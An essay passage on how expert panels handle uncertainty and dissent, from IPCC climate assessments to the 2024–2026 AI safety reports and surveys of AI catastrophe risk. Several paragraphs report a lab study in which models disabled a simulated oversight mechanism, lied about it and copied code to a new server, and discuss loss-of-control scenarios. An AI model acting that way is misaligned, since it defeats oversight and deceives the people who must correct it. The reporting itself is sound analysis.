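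Computer models do not remove the need for judgement either. One team ran a simple climate model 80,000 times against temperature records since 1856 and got a 90% range for climate sensitivity of 1.0 to 9.2°C. CCSP's writers took this as a sign that experts underestimate uncertainty. But the team used only one kind of evidence, while the experts also knew about ancient climates and individual feedbacks. Andrew Dessler did tell Carbon Brief that Charney's own margin was "way, way too small".

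### Should anyone average the experts?

A sponsor who pays for 16 interviews may want a single answer. Keith (1996), in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, considered whether to provide one, and Morgan generally advises against it. If experts have different theories of how the climate works, the average may describe nobody's view. For example, if one expert expects 1°C of warming and another expects 4°C, the average is 2.5°C, which both consider wrong. Averaging can also distort later calculations. If damage grows with the square of warming, the two forecasts imply damage of 1 and 16 units, or 8.5 on average, but 2.5°C of warming implies only 6.25. Morgan would rather show decision-makers each expert's view and let them check whether the difference changes the decision.

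*Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?* describes an experiment in which some climate scientists made choices that no single set of probabilities could explain. Their knowledge, even about climate sensitivity, was too vague to express as exact probabilities, so asking such scientists for exact odds makes them look surer than they are.

CCSP's writers disagree, arguing that a probability already expresses a person's uncertainty, so putting a range around it rarely adds anything. But they concede part of the objection by making an exception for single events. Two people may both give an event a 30% chance, one after years of study and the other as a quick guess, and a range around each figure would show the difference.

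Both sides assume that the experts know something useful about the future. In his 2014 article *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, Morgan treats that assumption as something to check beforehand. He distinguishes between knowing a lot about a subject and being able to predict it, and the more a prediction depends on how people and societies behave, the more he doubts it.

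### Putting numbers on "likely"

Assessment panels mostly expressed uncertainty in words, which readers understood in very different ways. In 1997 Morgan asked senior members of the US Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board what probability they attached to "likely" and "not likely" when discussing whether a chemical causes cancer. Their minimum probabilities for "likely" differed by a factor of more than 1,000, and one member's "likely" overlapped with another's "not likely".

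In 2000, Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote guidance for the IPCC's third report that proposed five levels of confidence, each with a range of probabilities, and a separate set of labels for the amount of evidence and the level of agreement among experts. They also wanted expert elicitation to become a regular part of IPCC assessments. The IPCC's science group preferred a scale of likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" (below 1%) to "virtually certain" (above 99%).

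Likelihood is the chance that something will happen, while confidence is how far to trust the statement about it. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and that can be said with very high confidence. If nobody knows whether the coin is fair, 50% may still be the best estimate, but it deserves less confidence. The early IPCC scales blurred this difference by giving numbers to both.

| Guidance | "High confidence" | "Likely" |
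|---|---|---|
| 2000, for the 2001 report | 67 to 95% | 66 to 90%, on the science group's own scale |
| 2005, for the 2007 report | About 8 chances in 10 of being correct | More than 66% |
| 2010, for the 2013–2014 reports | No number; authors judge evidence and agreement | 66 to 100% |

In 2004 the IPCC held a workshop for climate experts, users of their findings and communication researchers (IPCC, 2004). In the guidance that followed (IPCC, 2005), the organisers again asked authors to treat uncertainty consistently. The three working groups still expressed it differently. The science group mostly used likelihood, the impacts group used confidence, and the group on reducing emissions described evidence and agreement in words.

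The impacts group's 2007 report wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035. The IPCC withdrew the statement in January 2010. That March, the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. The council's committee found that the authors had not properly considered some reviewers' comments on the glacier passage.

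The committee also criticised the impacts group's use of the confidence scale. Authors had claimed high confidence in some statements that had little evidence behind them, and in others so vague that they were hard to refute. "Warming could harm some farms", for example, is almost certainly true, so an author can honestly claim high confidence in it, but a farmer learns nothing from it. The committee wanted all three groups to describe how well they understood each topic, and to give probabilities only where they had enough evidence.

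The IPCC's *AR5 Uncertainty Guidance Note* (2010) contains the revised rules for all three working groups. Authors now judge confidence by the quality and amount of evidence and by how far experts agree, and they no longer express it as a number. For example, if data are plentiful but specialists dispute the mechanism, authors may assign medium confidence.

Confidence ratings allow authors who disagree about whether an ice sheet will collapse to sign the same statement. They can all agree to give the possibility low confidence because that accurately describes the evidence. Under the older practice of printing only what everyone believed, they might have left the collapse out.

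### Sea level and the missing ice

The IPCC's sea-level forecasts show the effect of this change. In 2001 the IPCC expected extra snowfall to make Antarctica gain ice during the century. It considered a large loss of ice from West Antarctica very unlikely before 2100, in broad agreement with the 1982 workshop at Scripps. Then in 2002 the Larsen B ice shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula broke up within weeks, and glaciers behind it began to flow several times faster. Glaciers in Greenland sped up too. The ice-sheet models of the time could not reproduce this.

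The 2007 report assumed that ice would keep flowing into the sea at the rate of 1993–2003, because the old models were no longer trusted for this purpose and no replacement had been agreed. Its main table left out any further acceleration. Elsewhere, the summary stated that the upper figures would rise by 10 to 20 centimetres if ice flow increased in step with temperature. It added that larger values could not be ruled out and that it was giving no upper bound.

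| IPCC report | Period | Projected rise, all emission scenarios | Rapid ice loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1990 to 2100 | 9 to 88 cm | Authors thought a large West Antarctic loss very unlikely |
| 2007 | 1980–1999 to 2090–2099 | 18 to 59 cm | Main range omits further acceleration |
| 2013 | 1986–2005 to 2081–2100 | 26 to 82 cm | Antarctic collapse could add several tens of centimetres |
| 2021 | 1995–2014 to 2100 | 28 to 101 cm | Authors show a separate case approaching 2 metres |

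Some newspapers and critics compared 59 centimetres with 88 and reported that the IPCC had lowered its forecast, but the two reports covered different periods and treated uncertainty differently. The 2007 report noted that the earlier ranges would have been similar if they had been calculated with the same method, though few readers study the notes to a table. The heading over the figures also included the crucial words "excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow".

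People who had to build sea defences still needed an upper figure. In 2008 a Dutch government committee consulted its own experts and advised planning for a rise of 65 to 130 centimetres on the Dutch coast by 2100, including the effect of sinking land. Keith was also interviewing glaciologists around this time, and CCSP reports that the first eight gave even stronger signs of IPCC overconfidence than the aerosol experts had. Eight early responses passed on in a private message are weak evidence, but they suggest that specialists had opinions about the missing ice and that the IPCC had no agreed way to use them.

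In its 2021 report, the IPCC gave a likely range of 63 to 101 centimetres of sea level rise by 2100 under very high emissions. The graph of these projections also included a dashed line for a "low-likelihood, high-impact" case in which ice sheets became unstable. The IPCC could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150, though it had low confidence in these figures. Its evidence included a new expert elicitation and a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse, a process that many glaciologists doubted.

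This was much more useful to a coastal planner than the 2007 table. A city can plan ordinary housing for 1 metre and check whether a new power station would survive 2 metres. Readers may still misread "low confidence" as "improbable", when here it meant that the evidence was too thin and disputed for a firm estimate.

### Comparing the assessments

While the IPCC was revising its methods, other researchers compared assessments to find out why some worked better than others. The Global Environmental Assessment project, based at Harvard, began in the 1990s and produced Cash, Clark and their colleagues' research on credibility, legitimacy and relevance. In the 2006 book *Global Environmental Assessments*, project members argued that an assessment's influence comes less from the report than from long contact between experts and the people who use their work. Most of the assessments they studied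 had little direct effect on policy.

*Major Challenges to Achieving an Effective Assessment Process*, part of the National Academies' 2007 comparison of eight assessments, found that success depended heavily on the type of question. Panels did best when they described what was happening in nature and why. The main examples are the ozone assessments and the IPCC's science reports. The National Academies committee thought these panels succeeded partly because scientists already share rules for settling such questions. Panels that assessed the effects on people did much worse, because they needed local knowledge and had to weigh one group's losses against another's gains.

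The committee found that industry could give good technical advice when firms expected to gain from regulation, thought it was inevitable, or already had to comply. Before any of these conditions held, asking a company whether it could manage without a product was like asking it to approve its own regulation. This fits the success of the CFC technology panel, which began work after the Montreal Protocol.

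The committee also wanted panels to agree at the start on how they would handle dissent, and to explain the dissenting view openly. It thought experts should keep a veto over the scientific content of reports that governments review. It was also cautious about statistical error bars. For years, satellite and balloon data seemed to show too little warming several kilometres up, even after researchers allowed for random error. The discrepancy disappeared once they found mistakes in how they had processed the data.

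### Speaking with one voice

*Discerning Experts*, the 2019 book by Oppenheimer, Oreskes and colleagues, looks more closely at what happens inside a panel. The historian Stewart (2021) reports in a review that the research included 47 interviews with 42 scientists between 2009 and 2011. The book covers the American acid rain programme, the ozone assessments and forecasts for the West Antarctic ice sheet.

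The paper argues that panels try to speak with one voice. This can change their findings as well as their tone. Suppose every member of a panel accepts that the sea could rise by 20 to 60 centimetres, and a third of them think 150 is possible. If the panel prints only what everyone accepts, it will print 20 to 60 and leave out the higher figure, although nobody has refuted it. A panel made a similar omission in 2007, but mentioned it.

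But speaking with a single voice also has advantages. In the early 1980s governments could choose among rival ozone reports, and the joint assessment of 1985 made that much harder. The IPCC's newer confidence language keeps some of this benefit without hiding the disagreement, as long as the summary includes the disputed outcome.

The book argues that panels cannot completely separate facts from values. When governments ask whether melting ice is dangerous, for example, the answer depends on what loss people consider acceptable. The scientists interviewed had often turned to international assessments because they expected outsiders to see these as more objective than national ones. According to Stewart, this let them keep to science and still influence policy. He finds the argument refreshing but not new, and objects to its "rather sweeping generalizations" from three cases.

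### Do scientists err towards "least drama"?

Four of the researchers behind *Discerning Experts*, Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes, Jessica O'Reilly and Michael Oppenheimer, had made a stronger claim in 2013. They argued in *Climate Change Prediction* that scientists tend to err on the side of "least drama". They thought scientists value restraint and distrust emotion, and so hold dramatic findings to a higher standard of proof than mild ones. Their evidence included an earlier comparison of IPCC projections with measurements. The IPCC's best estimate was that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but satellites measured a rise of about 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006.

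Morgan describes a related problem with avoiding false alarms above all else. This may be a good rule for accepting journal papers, but in public decisions it assumes that doing nothing does little harm. A scientist who waits for stronger proof is being cautious about making a claim, whereas caution about a flood would lead an engineer to build a higher sea wall.

Herrando-Pérez et al. (2019) found that the IPCC's fifth assessment report used mostly moderate terms of confidence and likelihood, and called this language conservative. This is weaker evidence that the IPCC is too cautious than a failed forecast would be, because medium confidence may be justified. They also note that communication experts question whether so much emphasis on uncertainty encourages governments to do nothing.

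The older panels did not consistently err towards mild forecasts. Ozone assessors did so when they missed the Antarctic hole and predicted only about a third of the northern winter loss. But the Academy's 1979 estimate of 16.5% for the eventual ozone loss from CFCs was far above the roughly 6% that modellers calculated soon afterwards. The IPCC's 1990 forecast of 0.3°C of warming per decade was also too high. The actual rate has been nearer 0.2°C, partly because emissions of some gases grew more slowly than the scenario assumed. The Himalayan error also overstated the danger, and it got through several rounds of review.

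The claim fits better where assessors lacked a model for a dangerous process, as with polar clouds and fast-moving ice. They had no number to report, and readers could easily take the omission for a zero. Restraint may have made this worse, but the lack of a model would have caused much of the problem even if the scientists had been comfortable making dramatic claims.

### A few famous cases

All these comparisons rest on a small number of assessments that researchers already found interesting. The comparative studies include almost none of the many reports that the National Research Council produces each year. Researchers picked the ozone hole and the West Antarctic ice sheet knowing that the danger had turned out to be larger than assessors expected. Anyone who studies only such cases will find that experts were too cautious, whereas studying only false alarms would make experts look too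 quick to raise an alarm.

Hindsight also affects the explanations. The ozone treaty's success does not show that the assessments' international sponsors and strong chairman brought it about. To test that, researchers would also need assessments that had the same features but achieved nothing. They would have to choose their cases before looking at the outcomes. They would also have to score accuracy separately from influence, because a government may ignore a correct report, as Congress largely did with NAPAP's later findings, or act on one that later proves wrong.

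The studies are not fully independent either. All three cover climate assessments, and some scholars contributed to more than one line of research. Oppenheimer had been an IPCC author, which gave the book details that few outsiders could have found but also meant he was judging a process he had taken part in.

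## The first assessment bodies for AI, 2023–2026

In November 2023 the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where the attending countries agreed to back a scientific report on what advanced AI can do and how it might cause harm. Britain asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. Bengio says in a post on his website, *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, that the IPCC inspired the project. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio now co-chairs. Neither body copied the IPCC's line-by-line approval, so no government has to agree to the text of their reports.

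The Bletchley project is now a series, the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024, six months after the summit, and the first full edition in January 2025. Two shorter updates followed in October and November 2025, and the second edition came out in February 2026.

### A chair with the last word

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the project's rules. Each country that attended Bletchley nominates one person to an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. The chair appoints the writers and a group of senior scientific advisers. He also decides the report's scope and has the final say on its wording.

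In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe the arrangement differently, saying that the writing team, led by the chair, "jointly had full discretion" over the content. The two descriptions conflict only if the chair and the writers disagree, in which case the 2024 rules favour the chair. Those rules formally covered only the first report, but the 2026 edition still gives him "ultimate responsibility".

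A government therefore cannot block a sentence it dislikes, whereas one or two governments often could at the IPCC. The risk is that the text depends heavily on one person's judgement, which was also the complaint about William Nierenberg's acid rain panel. But nobody has to endorse the result, as the members of the *Changing Climate* committee had to endorse theirs. A disclaimer says the 2026 edition does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any government. The writers can therefore describe an opinion that most of them reject, which a panel that needs every member's signature might leave out. However, readers cannot tell how many of the more than 100 contributors accept a given statement.

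The rules also let advisers who still disagree with a near-final draft have their views printed in footnotes or an appendix. The contents page of the 2024 interim report lists a one-page section called "Differing views". The 2026 contents page has no such section, perhaps because the advisers had no objections left or because they preferred not to publish them. Only the advisers, most of them nominated by governments, have this right. A writer who loses an argument with the chair does not, although on a technical question readers would probably learn more from a writer's objection than from an adviser's.

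Specialists review early drafts of the chapters. The combined draft then goes to the advisory panel, the senior advisers, about 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies. The companies include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which make many of the systems under assessment. These companies have evidence that outsiders lack, much as the CFC manufacturers had the production figures. IPCC authors must respond to every review comment, whereas Bengio's writers consider the comments and use them "where appropriate".

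### How the writers describe the split over loss of control

The 2024 rules require the chair to avoid policy recommendations and to acknowledge "where and why there is disagreement" among experts. In the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) wrote that his team had tried to treat these disagreements with intellectual honesty. Computer Weekly's article on the report, *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*, focused mainly on the lack of agreement.

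The 2026 edition has a section on loss of control, meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. Bengio and colleagues write, "Experts disagree about the likelihood and potential severity of loss of control scenarios". Some experts find even human extinction plausible. Others do not, either because they think AI will never have the necessary capabilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues cite six works for the first view and four for the second, but these numbers do not measure how many experts hold each view.

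Experts disagree about what AI systems will be capable of, how they will behave and how they will be deployed. Each of these corresponds to a condition, and all three conditions would have to be met for the overall danger to arise. Even on capabilities, experts disagree about which ones an AI system would need and how advanced they would have to be. Separating the conditions helps two people who disagree about the overall danger find out which condition they disagree about. For example, one may doubt that AI systems will ever plan well enough, while the other may expect them to plan very well but trust companies to limit their access to important systems.

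The assessment also gives evidence that both sides can accept. In one laboratory test, some models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements about it when questioned. In the same study, a model copied code to a new server after researchers had told it that the code was its own. The assessment calls such behaviour rudimentary and concludes that the systems of early 2026 could not cause a loss of control. It adds that there is not enough evidence to know how the behaviour would develop in more capable systems. Experts who agree on all this can still disagree strongly, because their dispute is mostly about systems that nobody has built yet.

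The account gives no probabilities. Readers learn that opinions vary greatly, but not whether typical estimates are 1% and 5% or 0.01% and 50%. The first pair might lead to similar policies, while the second almost certainly would not. AI researchers have been asked for such numbers in surveys, though the surveys have their own problems.

The second edition did become more quantitative in other places. It used new work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that collects expert predictions, to present more specific scenarios and forecasts. It said that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. It also narrowed its scope to risks from the most capable general-purpose systems, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio explained that high uncertainty in this area made careful analysis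 more valuable, and that a narrower report would complement the UN panel's work.

### Losing the United States

The first reactions were fairly favourable, and researchers writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, thought the project had achieved a lot in a short time. Its institutional position is less secure. The UK government (2025) agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries found a permanent international home for it, and the UK's AI Security Institute was still helping to run the project in 2026.

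American political support also seems to have weakened. In May 2024 an official from the US Department of Commerce sat on the advisory panel. The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, lists the 29 nations that nominated advisers, including China but not the United States. American scientists still wrote parts of the report and American companies still reviewed it, so the project probably lost little expertise. The US absence matters more for legitimacy and for whether anyone acts on the findings, since the US government has more direct power over the leading AI companies than any other government.

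### Forty members from 2,600 applicants

The UN panel grew out of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement governments adopted in September 2024. The General Assembly created the panel by consensus on 26 August 2025. Under a July draft of the resolution (United Nations, 2025), the panel would write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, synthesising existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Its remit covers almost everything about AI except military uses, so it is much closer in breadth to the remit for *Changing Climate* than to Charney's single question.

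Governments agreed on far less about how the panel should work. Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that these countries wanted governments to have some say in running the panel and a larger part in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides settled on a vague resolution and left the panel to write its own procedures. It had many suggestions to draw on, including printed notes of dissent and approval by two-thirds votes, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed in *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025).

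According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join in the autumn of 2025. Three UN bodies reviewed them, and Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40. The criteria were expertise, a mix of disciplines, balance by region and gender, and the inclusion of developing countries. The final list has 19 women and 21 men, and no more than two people from any country. There were about 65 applicants for each place, so many lists could have met these criteria, and the reviewers must have had a lot of discretion.

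The Assembly appointed all 40 panel members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. An Associated Press story in Newsday adds that she criticised the "non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the panel's members and refused to "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence.

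The complaint about transparency has some merit, because published criteria do not show why one qualified applicant was chosen over another. The complaint about ceding authority is weaker, because the panel cannot set or recommend rules, and China and Russia have three members between them. But better procedures would not satisfy a government that thinks the UN should not assess AI at all. The Group of 77 (2026), however, which speaks for most developing countries at the UN, supported the list and regretted that anyone had called a vote.

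Other objections concerned individual members and the panel's design. Ukraine abstained because it believed the Russian member had close links to a large state-owned bank. *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance*, published by AEI, a free-market American think tank, warned that experts in poorer countries might struggle to work for the panel unpaid, which could lower the quality of its reports. Early IPCC organisers had a similar problem, which travel grants only partly solved.

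The British delegate urged the members to agree on how they would write reports and handle differences of opinion, and then to publish those procedures.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the authors | The chair | The Secretary-General proposes and the General Assembly appoints |
| Subject | Risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of all non-military AI |
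| Final say on the text | The chair | The panel as a whole |
| Rule for dissent | Advisers may add footnotes or an appendix | None published by July 2026 |
| Secretariat | UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute | UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, with other UN agencies |
| Time to first publication | About six months | About four months from the first meeting |

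### Disagreement in the UN panel's first report

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who had won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), released on 1 July, describes the panel's mandate as documenting "international scientific consensus and disagreements". The members state that the content represents a broad consensus and that nobody has to endorse every point. They affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" ("unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous").

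The members do best on economics. Forecasts of AI's effect range from less than 1% of extra productivity over ten years to a tenfold rise in output if machines take over nearly all work. The members print these forecasts and describe some of the assumptions behind them. They also cite a large expert elicitation in which most of the disagreement was within scenarios of AI progress rather than between them. Even if these experts had agreed on how fast AI would advance, they would still have disagreed about its effect on the economy.

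The members seem to have concluded too quickly from employment data that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. They report that employment fell by about 15% in relative terms among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect. But Bengio and colleagues had reported in February that national studies in both countries found no overall effect on employment, and that the losses appeared in other studies, which looked at younger workers. The contrast may therefore be between age groups rather than countries.

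The members treat elections inconsistently. In one passage, they write without qualification of "documented cases" in which AI-generated fakes heavily influenced elections. In a later box, they note that some experts link recent election disputes to AI-enabled interference and others contest this.

The largest omission is that the members never mention that experts are divided over how likely or severe a loss of control would be. They also leave this disagreement out of their list of evidence gaps, which covers seven other subjects. They do write that the risk "grows significantly" as AI systems get more freedom to act, and that reliable ways of keeping control over highly autonomous systems are lacking. They warn that the gap between capabilities and risk management may lead to catastrophe. Each statement is defensible, and someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely could accept most of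 them.

The UN panel knew about the division. Its report cites the 2026 Safety Report several times, and four panel members (Bengio, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf) contributed to the Safety Report. Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the UN panel's secretariat, is on the Safety Report's advisory panel. Because of this overlap, agreement between the two reports is weak evidence, as it was among the three groups of aircraft modellers who used the same rate coefficient.

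The Safety Report showed disagreement about loss of control better than the UN report did, even though it was under a single chair's control and the UN report was written by 40 equal members. The Safety Report's rules required its chair to explain where and why experts disagreed, and its writers did not have to reach a common position. The UN members had a similar mandate but no published method for carrying it out, and they had about three months to find wording that 40 people could broadly accept. Those conditions favour statements that nobody strongly objects to.

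### Arguments about independence

A week after the panel published its preliminary report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had smoothed over its disagreements. They wanted it to publish a threshold for consensus, a way of handling minority positions and a consistent vocabulary for confidence. The complaint about smoothing over disagreements fits the report's pages on loss of control well, but not its pages on economics.

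They also thought the panel gave frontier AI and catastrophic risk too much prominence compared with the harm that existing systems do to disadvantaged people. They suspected this reflected the interests of some prominent members, although they did not question those members' integrity. This dispute over emphasis is part of the disagreement that the report leaves out. Readers could better judge whether catastrophic risk deserved so much space if the report included the reasons for doubting it.

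They strongly criticise the panel's disclosures. The UN requires members to declare their financial, professional and personal interests, but the panel had published no individual declarations. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. The report lists its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amount each gave. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence of improper influence. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so she is not an opponent of the idea.

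They were also unsure whether governments could filter the panel's findings. The UN says the findings are not subject to its review or approval, and the members say they had full discretion over the content. Governments therefore have no formal power to filter the findings, but they still choose the members, and UN staff still support the work. Oweke reports that governments had not wanted the UN's digital technology office to provide the secretariat, yet that office now coordinates it.

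The launch may have made the panel look less neutral to people who doubt catastrophic risk. In a press release from the United Nations (2026), Bengio said that science could not guarantee AI would not cause catastrophic harm. Ressa went further and called the risks, including those "to our species", too high. Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). As a politician, he is free to say so, but Ressa co-chairs a panel that is supposed to leave value judgements to governments, and whether a risk is too high is partly a value judgement. Robert Watson mostly kept his views on regulation to himself for this reason when he ran the ozone assessments.

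### When the evidence changes within months

Oweke notes that an IPCC assessment cycle takes six to seven years. The UN panel's members cite a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. At the slower rate, that length would grow more than a thousandfold in six years. Between two annual reports, it would grow about threefold at the slower rate and eightfold at the faster one.

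According to the United Nations report, the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025, when the first full edition of the Safety Report came out, to 88% in 2026. On CyberGym, which asks AI agents to reproduce known security flaws in real software, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. An accurate description of the January 2025 results would have been badly out of date by the time the UN panel published its preliminary report, and the panel's first comprehensive report is not due until 2027.

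Such a jump weakens the argument that AI systems will never have the capabilities needed to cause a catastrophe, at least where that argument relied on their failure at tasks like these. It provides almost no evidence about whether the systems would use those capabilities against people, or whether monitoring would catch them if they did. Assessors may have to revise what they write about capabilities several times a year, while their account of the other disagreements could stay accurate for much longer.

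Working faster has drawbacks. The UN members left wider consultation with outside experts until after publication, and small errors got through. Their executive summary says that over 60% of American jobs in 2018 were new since 1945, while the economics chapter gives roughly 60% and a starting date of 1940. The panel can also publish short thematic briefs between annual reports, but Oweke says these get less scientific scrutiny.

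Some decisions will be made too quickly for anyone to prepare even a brief. Tucker and colleagues recount that in June 2026 a US Commerce Department directive forced Anthropic to disable two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. The suspension lasted 18 days, which was too short to commission, write and review an assessment, so officials who wanted one would have had to use what was already published.

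## Applying the older practices to disputes about AI catastrophe

A US directive on 12 June 2026 forced Anthropic to disable two of its models. At the time, an official who wanted to know how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe could have found published estimates from about 0.1% to more than 20%. The estimates varied partly because of real disagreement and partly because surveys had asked about different things. Guy Brasseur sorted out a similar confusion between the American and British ozone reports in 1980.

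### What the surveys asked

The best-known figures come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers to one question, on human extinction or equally permanent and severe disempowerment. Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a Delphi study in late 2025, published as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In a Delphi study, experts rate risks anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their ratings. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions). Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of researchers in more than 90 countries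 on what worried them most about AI.

| Survey | Who answered | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 1,321 researchers | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, with no end date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | 272 AI experts | Catastrophe by 2030 from AI with dangerous capabilities | Mean 21.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | AI experts on its panel | By 2100, AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
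| Karanam | 3,718 answers from researchers | Their greatest worry about AI | 3.4% named existential risk |

Saeri and colleagues' figure is the highest largely because they defined catastrophe broadly, as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. Experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than a 10% chance of causing such a catastrophe within five years if nobody added new safeguards. This is compatible with the lower estimate from the institute's panel, which judged a far worse event, the death of more than 800 million people. That panel's median expert gave it a 1% chance by 2030 even if AI progress was rapid.

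The two studies also summarise their answers differently. Saeri and colleagues report means, while the institute reports medians. A few very high answers raise a mean much more than a median. In the 2023 survey, the 1,321 answers have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

Karanam presents the London result as evidence that most AI researchers are not preoccupied with extinction. It is weaker evidence about how likely they think extinction is, because a researcher who gives it a 5% chance may still worry most about people using AI to do harm, the most common answer at 10.6%. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Policy preferences like these are no better a guide to how likely researchers think extinction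 is, because some people would slow down for a 1% risk and others would accept 10%.

Survey results can depend as much on who is asked and how the question is worded as on what people believe. Before a public event at Harvard about existential risk from AI, the audience's mean answer to a question adapted from the 2023 survey was 50.5%. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most. As an example of the effect of wording, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a gap of more than 69 years between researchers' median dates for the full automation of labour and for machines that can do most professions as well as a typical person.

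Even a well-designed survey loses a lot of information if it reports only the median. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. In 2025, for instance, the median forecast that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040 was 60%, but a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or higher and another quarter put it at 30% or lower.

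### What eight weeks of argument changed

The institute had already tested whether discussion would bring the two sides closer to agreement. From June to October 2022 it ran a tournament for 169 superforecasters and specialists, and rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. At the end, the median AI expert gave human extinction from AI by 2100 a 3% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. The specialists also gave extinction from any cause a higher chance, 6% compared with the superforecasters' 1%, according to one of the organisers in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

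The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises a smaller study that followed. It brought together 11 specialists who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, arguing and questioning each other. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical concerned participant 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but neither had changed its views much. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

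The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was a finding by independent evaluators that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that learning whether one of the strongest candidates had occurred would close the gap by only about 5%, or one percentage point out of 20, averaged over the possible answers. A surprising answer could move people much further. The two sides mostly expected to see similar things in the next few years and to interpret them differently. The three explanations of the ozone hole were much easier to test, because each predicted different gases inside it and an aircraft could measure them within weeks.

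The two groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance at 30% and the concerned group put it at 40%. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon and how suddenly things could go wrong. A panel that asked only about the risk by 2100 would have missed this.

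Past accuracy has not settled whether to believe superforecasters or specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared both groups' 2022 forecasts with events on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well overall.

### Three averages of the same two opinions

Suppose a panel has two camps, and both accept that a catastrophe requires three steps. The probabilities here are invented, and each one assumes that the earlier steps have already happened.

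| Step | Concerned camp | Sceptical camp |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems become capable of causing a catastrophe | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Some of those systems act in ways that would cause one | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| People fail to stop them | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| All three | 24% | 0.1% |

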